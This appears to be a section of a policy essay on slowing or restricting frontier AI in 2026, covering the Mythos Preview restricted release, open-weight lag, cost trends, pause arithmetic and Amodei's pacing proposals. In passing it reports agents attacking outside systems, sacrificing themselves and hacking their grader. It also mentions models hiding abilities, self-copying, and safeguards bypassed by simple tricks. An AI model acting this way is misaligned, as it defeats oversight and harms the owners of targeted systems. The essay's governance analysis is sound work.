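
Hendrycks and colleagues argue that technologies should spread widely if they help defenders more than attackers, but should be restricted if they favour attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They would restrict AI help with biological weapons and with attacks on critical infrastructure, the latter partly because power and water companies may leave software unpatched for years.

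Their plan has three parts. Two of them, security for model weights and safeguards on the models, use the tools above. Hendrycks and colleagues would rather hold developers partly liable for catastrophic misuse than license their models, because the best safeguards change too quickly for most regulators to follow. The third part treats AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that recorded each chip's buyer, inspectors would check that the chips were where the records placed them, and a chip that detected it had crossed a forbidden border could shut itself down.

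Aschenbrenner expected the broadest controls to come after an American victory. China and other countries would get a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits on dangerous technology and giving up their own superintelligence projects. His model was the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries renounced nuclear weapons and kept access to nuclear power. A coalition that controlled the whole frontier could enforce limits that nobody can enforce today. But the plan offers no protection during the race, and it gives the winner even more power.

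Amodei wants binding rules sooner. Until 2026, Anthropic had mainly supported laws that made companies disclose their safety work. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that Mythos Preview had shown that disclosure was not enough, and proposed regulating frontier models like aircraft. A qualified third party would test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable. Companies would also have to protect their model weights and promptly report serious incidents.

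The testers could belong to a government agency or to private organisations that the government inspected. To prevent abuse, officials would be allowed to use the power to block only for the four named dangers, with protections against political favouritism. Easy alignment would remove one of those dangers but leave most of the proposal's purpose intact.

A release can be reversed only while the developer controls the model, so open-weight models would have to be tested before release. Lawfare, discussing government approval of releases more generally, warns that an arbitrary process with unclear standards is unlikely to make AI much safer, and that some of the worst dangers may come from models a company uses only internally. Amodei's proposal partly answers the first objection because it names specific dangers and uses outside testers. The second is harder to answer, because a company's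 leaders could misuse an unreleased model.

Amodei would coordinate the tests among democracies. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that inspectors need access wherever the danger is, and that countries left out of writing the rules have little reason to follow them. This is a serious problem for controls on misuse, because Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models. Ryan would involve the United Nations but notes that talks on inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001 after a decade of work.

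### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is the clearest test so far of restriction without a pause. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that the model could build exploits (working attacks on software flaws) with little human help. Anthropic gave access only to the roughly 50 partners in Project Glasswing. WaveSpeed's *What Is Claude Mythos Preview?* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them. Many partners used the model to write fixes as well as to find flaws. Simon Willison, a programmer who had no part in the project, supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

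On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such a model eventually, far more than the 200 included so far.

The American government then imposed a much blunter restriction, using export controls to suspend all access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations with the government's approval. The episode showed that officials could already stop the use of a model without the law Amodei had proposed or the protections he wanted in it.

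Mythos Preview's lead over other companies' models lasted about three weeks. On 30 April, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview (Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, 2026). No earlier model had completed it. On expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). The security expert Bruce Schneier noted in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) that anyone could use OpenAI's model. It had safeguards, however, so attackers could not simply use every capability the testers had measured.

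Open-weight models took a few months longer to complete the same simulated attack. Kimi K3, released in July by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did so once in ten attempts. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, examined it jointly with AISI and still placed it well below the frontier (CAISI, 2026). When asked to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's software into attacks, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, whereas the best models did so with about 20 of the flaws.

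Another Chinese company, Z.ai, followed with GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues published this for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their finding about GLM-5.3's ability fits outside tests. In June, Anthropic had expected many companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, and the first open-weight one appeared in less than three.

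It is unclear whether the delay did any good. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls arguing that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April, since little had changed more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3. "Black October" followed, with a flood of reports of critical software flaws and a rise in reported hacks. Lambert says he largely stands by his argument but is nervous about it. I don't think the calm after GLM-5.3 proves much about April, because by August defenders had had four months to find and repair flaws. October also doesn't prove that open-weight models did the damage, since many of the reports came from people trying to fix software.

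The repairs can also help attackers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), GLM-5.3 worked out flaws in the Firefox browser from fixes that its maker, Mozilla, had published but not yet sent to users. It then built attacks on six recent versions of Firefox. For about $1,000 of computing power, it produced a web page that could read the files of anyone who visited it. Giving defenders a head start therefore helps less if users wait weeks for the resulting repairs.

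### How far open-weight models trail

AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were 4–7 months behind the frontier in hacking, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025. It matched each open-weight model to an older closed model that performed similarly, both on separate tasks and on simulated networks. Barry used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. CAISI also compared general abilities. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports results on three harder simulated networks. The table gives the main comparisons.

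| What the test covers | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Simulated network | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |
| General abilities | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| Index of hacking ability | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | The frontier at the time | 6–7 months |
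| Harder simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 5 months |

Barry's figure would put GLM-5.3 level with the frontier of January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared. That is less alarming than Anthropic's comparison, but both can be right if GLM-5.3 is unusually good at building exploits and weaker at the other skills in the index. The lag is several months by either measure, and AISI thinks it has stayed about the same since July. These tests cover hacking and general ability, so they don't show how far open-weight models trail in biology.

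Open-weight models were also cheaper in AISI's July tests. A long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that could run on a single consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. People can run such models without a data centre, so there is no company to check their identity.

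### Why restrictions decay

The frontier costs more to reach each year, but any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. If the cost falls threefold a year, a model that costs $1 billion to train today will cost

$1 billion ÷ 3⁵ = $4.1 million

after five years. A government could watch the few companies that can spend $1 billion on a model. Thousands of companies, universities and rich individuals could spend $4 million.

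The real rate may be faster. Egan reported that the computing power needed for a given ability halves about every eight months, or falls about 2.8-fold a year. On the figures Belrose used, computing power has also become about 1.3 times cheaper each year. Together, these trends cut the cost of a given ability about 3.7-fold a year. The forum post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* estimates a much faster fall in the computing power needed to catch up with an existing ability, and a comment under it derives a 16- to 26-fold yearly fall from part of the same data. The table applies these rates to the $1 billion model.

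| Yearly fall in cost | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $333 million | $111 million | $4.1 million |
| 3.7-fold | $268 million | $72 million | $1.4 million |
| 16-fold | $63 million | $3.9 million | $950 |
| 60-fold | $17 million | $280,000 | $1.29 |

The fastest rates cannot last five years, because they would bring the cost of training a frontier-class model down to $1.29. They could last one or two years, which is longer than open-weight models currently lag behind the frontier.

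The cost of running a model matters to attackers who can get one without training it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given test score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, with about threefold due to better algorithms. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* gives the same range. For example, scoring about 27 percent on a hard mathematics test took 43 million tokens (the pieces of text a model produces) in April 2025 and 5 million that December. The later model cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold. Running costs are already hardly a barrier to hacking, since a typical break-in by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

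Rules based on computing power, including Amodei's, also become weaker as the computing power needed for a given ability falls. Suppose the first model with a dangerous ability uses just enough computing power to trigger a test. At Egan's rate, another developer could build its equal 16 months later with a quarter of that amount and avoid the test. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but they would then have to test more and more models from smaller and smaller developers.

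### Surveillance, power and brittle defences

This decay is the basis of Toner's argument against long-term nonproliferation. She imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, governments could guard a few stockpiles. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Controls on AI would likewise become more invasive and less effective each year. She makes an exception for rules aimed at the frontier. Chip export controls cannot stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but they can limit who builds the huge computing clusters that the newest models require.

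Toner's objection is strong against permanent controls, but Hendrycks and colleagues are less committed to those than she suggests. They write that nonproliferation is not a permanent solution to misuse, but gives governments time to make society more resilient. Toner supports delaying open-weight releases. She suspects that many advocates of nonproliferation also want only a short delay, and that they talk about terrorists partly because their fear of an AI takeover sounds strange. If alignment is easy, that fear is much less justified, which weakens one reason for keeping controls after they become invasive. A law that expired after a year or two unless legislators renewed it would address much of her criticism.

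In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan worry more about the power that restrictions give the state. Effective nonproliferation would require officials to decide which models companies may publish, and perhaps to control access to models that stay on a developer's computers. Kapoor and Narayanan expect each new technology to bring demands for more such powers. They recall that the American government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it, and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and later governments undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

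Encryption favours their argument because it mainly protects people. Wide access to a model that could design a pandemic would not have the same benefit. Their example of programs that automatically search for software flaws is closer to the present case. Those tools have been free for years, and defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders could examine their own systems more thoroughly. This is a good reason to restrict help with hacking less than help with biological weapons.

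Restrictions also concentrate power in companies. Davidson and colleagues describe exclusive access as one route to a coup, and releasing a model only to vetted users deliberately makes access exclusive. Sharing the model with more independent groups, as they recommend, would reduce that danger but give thieves more accounts to steal, so no level of access is safest against both coups and terrorists.

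Finally, Kapoor and Narayanan call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single barrier. One discovery that made training much cheaper could break it, and the damage would be worse if nobody had prepared. They accept that restricting access may help in the short run, and governments can strengthen defences at the same time. But they explain why governments might neglect those defences. An official can quickly give orders to a few AI companies, whereas protecting hospitals, schools and power grids requires funding from legislators and work by thousands of organisations.

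### How much a few months can do

Once a model with a dangerous ability exists, pausing work on its successor does not stop that ability from spreading. If an open-weight equivalent arrives five months later, the defence in the earlier example, which takes 18 months, would leave society exposed for 13 months. A restriction that delayed the open-weight model would shorten that time, but halting the leading labs would not if followers could catch up without copying them. A pause is better at preventing abilities that nobody has yet, and at keeping new ones from arriving faster than defenders can deal with them.

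Restriction can therefore replace a pause as protection against misuse only if it lasts until the defences are in place. Five months may be enough for a large company that fixes its own software and can send updates to users within days. It is too short for volunteers who have thousands of software flaws to fix, or for a hospital that cannot easily replace old equipment. Vaccines against an engineered disease might take years, so limits on AI help with biology would have to last several times as long as the limits on hacking have so far.

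Limits that long would need the agreement of the developers who publish open-weight models, most importantly those in China. A pause would also need their agreement, and would require them to give up more. Developers who refuse to withhold one dangerous ability are unlikely to stop building better models.

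## Choosing a strategy when the difficulty is unknown

Governments and companies have to choose a strategy before anyone knows how hard alignment is. It is tempting to pick the most likely answer and plan for that. But suppose a developer thinks there is an 80 percent chance that alignment is easy, in which case racing carries a 1 percent risk of disaster, and a 20 percent chance that it is hard, in which case the risk is 40 percent. The most likely risk is 1 percent, but the average risk is

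(0.8 × 1%) + (0.2 × 40%) = 8.8%.

In the earlier example of a two-sided race, breaking a mutual pause was worthwhile only if the risk was below about 6.7 percent. A developer that planned for the most likely case would break the pause, while one that used the average risk would keep the pause if it trusted its rival. With these numbers, a developer should be more than 85 percent sure that alignment is easy before it breaks a pause.

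The same problem affects decisions about delay. In the earlier arithmetic, a one-year pause lost 30 million lives and removed a tenth of the risk of extinction. If alignment is easy, that reduction in risk saves 8 million lives on average, for a net loss of 22 million. If alignment is hard, it saves 320 million, for a net gain of 290 million. Weighted by the developer's own odds, the pause saves a net 40 million lives or so, even though it will probably lose more lives than it saves.

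This result depends on the pause reducing the risk if alignment is hard. If the problem were so hard that a year's work removed only a hundredth of the risk, the pause would save 32 million lives, which would barely offset the harm from pausing. A short pause helps most when alignment is hard enough to be dangerous but a year's work can still reduce the risk meaningfully.

A pause is only partly reversible. A country that gives up its lead may never regain it, and ending the pause would not bring back the people who died waiting for better medicine. This weakens the argument, sometimes made, that a pause is the cautious choice because it can be undone, unlike extinction.

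Finding out how hard alignment is, and pausing only if it is hard, would save about 58 million lives on average in the example, compared with 40 million for pausing regardless. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith calls gaining the ability to pause "building the brakes". He thinks the case for having brakes is strong even for someone who does not yet want to use them. He says people who accept that humanity might survive only by slowing down, but refuse to make that possible, are in effect saying "our plan is to die" if slowing down proves necessary.

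### Strategies in easy, middling and hard worlds

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin et al., 2024) compares three broad strategies. Cooperative development leaves several developers in place, regulates them, and uses aligned AI to build defences before dangerous AI spreads. In a national project, the United States or an alliance takes control of its labs and races for a dominant position. A global moratorium slows or halts frontier AI development through international controls on large training runs.

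The table shows which strategy they think suits each combination of difficulty and time. Time means the years until AI can fully replace a remote worker. Alignment is easy if existing techniques are enough, middling if developers need methods that are still experimental, and hard if they need fundamentally new ones or if no method works.

| Time left | Easy | Middling | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | National project, or a moratorium if time is very short | National project or moratorium | Moratorium |
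| 5 to 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development with stronger oversight, or a national project | Moratorium |
| Over 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |

The top row matters most now, since the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. In that row, the choice between racing and stopping remains open even if alignment is easy. Martin and colleagues think a moratorium can still make sense, because misuse and social upheaval become more dangerous when people have little time to prepare. They also make a case for a national project in the same situation, because one tightly controlled developer could keep dangerous abilities away from criminals. That case looks weaker now that open-weight models trail the frontier by a few months, and a single project also concentrates power.

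The table also assumes that a government has no other reason to prefer one strategy and that all three are possible. Martin and colleagues consider cooperative development the easiest to bring about and a moratorium the hardest. They also compare how easily a government could change course:

- From cooperative development, it could move to either of the others.
- From a national project, it would struggle to move to anything else, because rivals would already be racing and would have little trust left.
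- From a moratorium, it could return to cooperative development, though faster chips might cause a sudden jump in AI. Moving to a national project looks infeasible.

This is a good reason to begin with cooperative development when the difficulty is unknown. But flexibility helps only if there is time to use it. A government that waits for clear evidence that alignment is hard may get it when only a few months remain, while a moratorium could take years to negotiate.

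Barnett and Scher compare the risks of four possible futures. In the first, countries build an "off switch" (the laws, institutions and technical means to halt AI development when they choose) and eventually use it. Another, light regulation, is close to the present arrangement.

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Permanent bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
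| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

If alignment were easy, every entry in the first column would be low. A halt would still do at least as well as each alternative in the other three columns, so on these ratings it would remain the best choice. But the ratings leave out the benefits people would forgo during a halt, which Barnett and Scher list separately as a drawback. They think a halt might have to last decades. At 30 million lives a year, a 20-year halt would lose 600 million lives. To make up for that, it would have to lower the risk of extinction from misuse, war and the rest by 7.5 percentage points, which most people who believed alignment was easy would not expect.

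An off switch, meaning the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI, is much easier to defend than a halt to AI development. Barnett and Scher argue that even people sceptical about misalignment should want an off switch, because it would also help against terrorism and instability between states.

Carlsmith takes a position between a race and a decades-long halt. He estimates that another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of losing control by 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on whether one counts present lives or humanity's survival. He expects the first few years of a slowdown to meet that threshold easily if the initial risk is moderately high. He also criticises advocates who would maintain restraint at a risk of 1 percent or less without asking how fast the risk is falling, or who demand something like a formal proof of safety before work resumes.

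### The most optimistic developer

Even if most developers judge the danger correctly, one that underestimates it may decide what happens. Suppose the true risk of disaster is 10 percent and five developers estimate it independently. Their estimates are unbiased and have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so about two-thirds fall between 5 and 15 percent. The lowest of the five will average about 4.2 percent. That is below the 6.7 percent threshold, so the most optimistic developer breaks the pause, even though the true risk makes this a mistake.

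The others then have a reason to follow, because in the earlier example joining a race that has already begun is always better than staying out. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It gets worse when there are more developers and less severe when their estimates are closer together.

| Developers | Lowest estimate, 5-point spread | Chance that someone races | Lowest estimate, 2-point spread | Chance that someone races |
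|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 7.2% | 44% | 8.9% | 9% |
| 5 | 4.2% | 77% | 7.7% | 22% |
| 10 | 2.3% | 95% | 6.9% | 39% |

If the five developers pooled their estimates and all acted on the average, the chance of a race would fall from 77 percent to about 7 percent. Pooling works because independent errors tend to cancel out, so it would not help if all five relied on the same misleading test.

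Letting any developer veto further progress would cause the opposite problem. The most pessimistic developer, whose estimate is the highest of the five and averages about 15.8 percent, could block progress that was safe enough.

Real estimates are probably less reliable than these. People who thought AI too dangerous to build often chose not to work at AI companies, so the decision-makers there are more optimistic than experts in general. They also stand to make a great deal of money. If these effects lowered every estimate by two points, the chance that at least one of five developers would race would rise from 77 to 92 percent.

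Some developers may dismiss the danger. Carlsmith points out that such a developer will race whatever the others do, and will not even want an agreement under which everyone slows down. That developer would be right if alignment is easy. But with many developers, at least one will probably want to race whether or not it is safe, so a well-informed company's decision to race is weak evidence that alignment is easy.

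### How positions changed in 2026

In January 2026, Amodei thought a substantial slowdown in AI development was essentially impossible. By September he was asking for one. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) describes this change as a reversal.

The first broad appeal came from employees in a July petition. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the American government only for help in developing the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It does not ask anyone to slow down yet, so people with very different views of alignment could sign it. The signatories include Jan Leike, who thinks alignment is going well, and Jakub Pachocki, who thinks that no lab can safely keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

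Their colleagues gave various reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", while Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that society might not be ready for the rate of progress. The statement mentions the danger of losing control and the need for time to develop security measures.

In September, Amodei (2026) said in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems during testing, in the incident disclosed in July. He was alarmed that the agents had sacrificed themselves for their group's success and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar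 but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

He proposed three steps, which developers and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such coordination difficult.
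3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

In 2023, Amodei saw little point in a pause because models then could not act coherently in the world. Studying them to learn about dangerous agents would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn human psychology. He thinks researchers could now learn a great deal from existing models, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

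Much of this argument would fail if alignment were easy. The next table groups the two documents' main reasons for slowing down by how much of each would still hold.

| Reason for slowing down | What remains if alignment is easy |
|---|---|
| Swarms of agents may attack targets nobody chose | Very little, though people could order such attacks |
| Alignment research needs more time | Nothing |
| AI that builds AI may outrun human understanding and control | The control problem goes, but society still has less time to adapt |
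| Competition makes companies cut corners | Alignment is cheap enough to keep, but companies may still neglect safeguards against misuse |
| Defenders need time to develop security measures | All of it |
| The public should have a say in how people use AI | All of it |

Amodei's two stated reasons are mostly about control. Someone convinced that alignment is easy could therefore reject his main argument and still support some of his proposals.

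Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the call on 12 September, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026). Their support shows that the heads of rival companies were willing to discuss a slowdown, which helps build the trust that a stag hunt requires. But executives give up nothing by backing a proposal that does not yet bind anyone.

President Trump was less willing because he wanted to keep America's lead. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), his administration still agreed to the AI hotline with China, and its White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry.

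Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition makes the dangers worse but questions whether the industry should police itself. When Amodei made his proposal, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would preserve Anthropic's lead. This is a good reason to have a government or another outside body decide how fast companies may go, although the proposal could still be right even if it benefits Anthropic.

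The November essay, *Part 2*, proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that careful developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

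Easy alignment would strengthen all three of these reasons. If alignment proved hard, the third would fail and the first would be much weaker, because it would matter less which country built an AI that nobody could control. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei's choice of a slowdown over a pause depends on that belief.

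Anthropic also took two steps of its own. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that it also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reports the delay.

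In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) argues that the waiting period is hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In his view, Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when he should stop the car.

The arithmetic supports part of this criticism. Häggström supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from extremely dangerous AI. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 12 weeks. Parekh reports that Amodei wants the law to require waits of 60 to 90 days, and six of those would total 12 to 18 months. Only the longer waits come close to the year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the danger. Even they would delay progress by less than their total, because researchers could keep working with older models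 in the meantime.

Häggström compares AI development to driving a car toward a cliff. The comparison assumes that continuing is likely to be fatal, which people who expect easy alignment dispute. Whether to pause depends on how great the danger is, but the ability to pause is worth having while the danger is uncertain.

### Options that suit several worlds

Some measures are useful whether alignment is easy or hard. They matter most while nobody knows which it is, because a government can begin them without first convincing others of how hard alignment is.

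If alignment is hard, countries need to verify that their rivals have stopped. Even if it is easy, they need to check promises about military AI and find hidden projects that could help terrorists. Chips are the easiest to monitor, but better methods let developers do more with fewer of them. Carlsmith calculates that, at the recent rate of improvement, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Monitoring chips could therefore support a slowdown of a few years, or a longer one if the rules tightened as methods improved. Monitoring research itself would require surveillance that Carlsmith finds frightening, and someone who thinks alignment is easy would have little reason to accept it.

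International inspection also raises a problem of secrecy. An American regulator can examine an American company's methods without passing them to its competitors, much as aviation authorities inspect aircraft designs. But Carlsmith fears that an international body with Chinese staff could not convince the United States that its secrets were safe, and that one with American staff could not convince China. Countries could count each other's chips without solving this problem, but they could not easily judge whether a rival's next model was safe to train. That makes it easier for two countries to agree on a halt than on when to end it.

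A government could begin with a much smaller step. In *Pick Your Poison*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, Mowshowitz suggests waiving competition law so that AI companies can discuss safety, test each other's models and make agreements. He would then open the same channels to China and prepare the physical means of monitoring. Shared tests would bring the companies' estimates of the danger closer together, making it less likely that one unusually optimistic company starts a race. The waiver should be narrow, because companies allowed to discuss how fast to develop AI could also use those talks to fix prices.

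Embedded evaluators are outsiders with continuing access to an AI company. They can see how it trains its models and whether it keeps its promises, whereas ordinary tests examine a finished model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. If alignment is hard, they may notice warning signs that the company has missed or played down. If it is easy, they can still look for models with secret loyalties and check safeguards against misuse.

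Evaluators are weakest when the company they evaluate chooses them. According to the Cognitive Revolution podcast, auditors have told its host for years that their top priority has to be getting invited back. A law could remove that pressure by letting a public body appoint the evaluators and protecting their access. Evaluators who can only write reports can't stop a training run, so the law would also need to specify what happens when they find something wrong.

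Developers and governments can decide in advance what evidence would make them slow down. Otherwise they will argue about the evidence when it arrives, with money and national pride at stake. After OpenAI disclosed the break-ins in July, Amodei did not call for a slowdown until September, and Anthropic did not announce its 14-day wait until the end of November. If AI progress keeps accelerating, a four-month delay may soon be too long.

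A condition could be a test result, such as a model hiding its abilities from its developers, or an event, such as an agent copying itself to outside computers without permission. It is difficult to choose how sensitive to make the condition. The developer in the earlier example thinks there is a 20 percent chance that alignment is hard. Suppose one test detects hard alignment 75 percent of the time and gives a false alarm 10 percent of the time when alignment is easy. A more sensitive test raises these rates to 95 percent and 30 percent. The table shows the average number of lives that each policy would save.

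| Policy | Lives saved on average |
|---|---|
| Never pause | 0 |
| Pause for a year regardless | 40 million |
| Pause if the first test gives a warning | 42 million |
| Pause if the more sensitive test gives a warning | 50 million |
| Pause only if alignment is really hard | 58 million |

The first test is barely better than always pausing, because missing a hard problem loses far more than a needless year of delay. The more sensitive test is better, even though it triples the false alarms. But its advantage would disappear if each needless pause were likely to last many years. Frequent false alarms could also make people ignore the next warning, and the table doesn't include this effect.

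The agreement therefore also has to say when developers may resume. Carlsmith prefers conditions that developers must meet again at each new level of AI ability, instead of one long pause that ends when somebody declares the problem solved. He would let the standard change with circumstances. For example, if a secret project were catching up, it might be safer to let a careful developer continue despite some remaining risk than to let a careless one overtake it. This flexibility is sensible, but it gives every developer an excuse to resume early by claiming that a rival is close behind. Without verification, nobody else could tell whether the claim was true.
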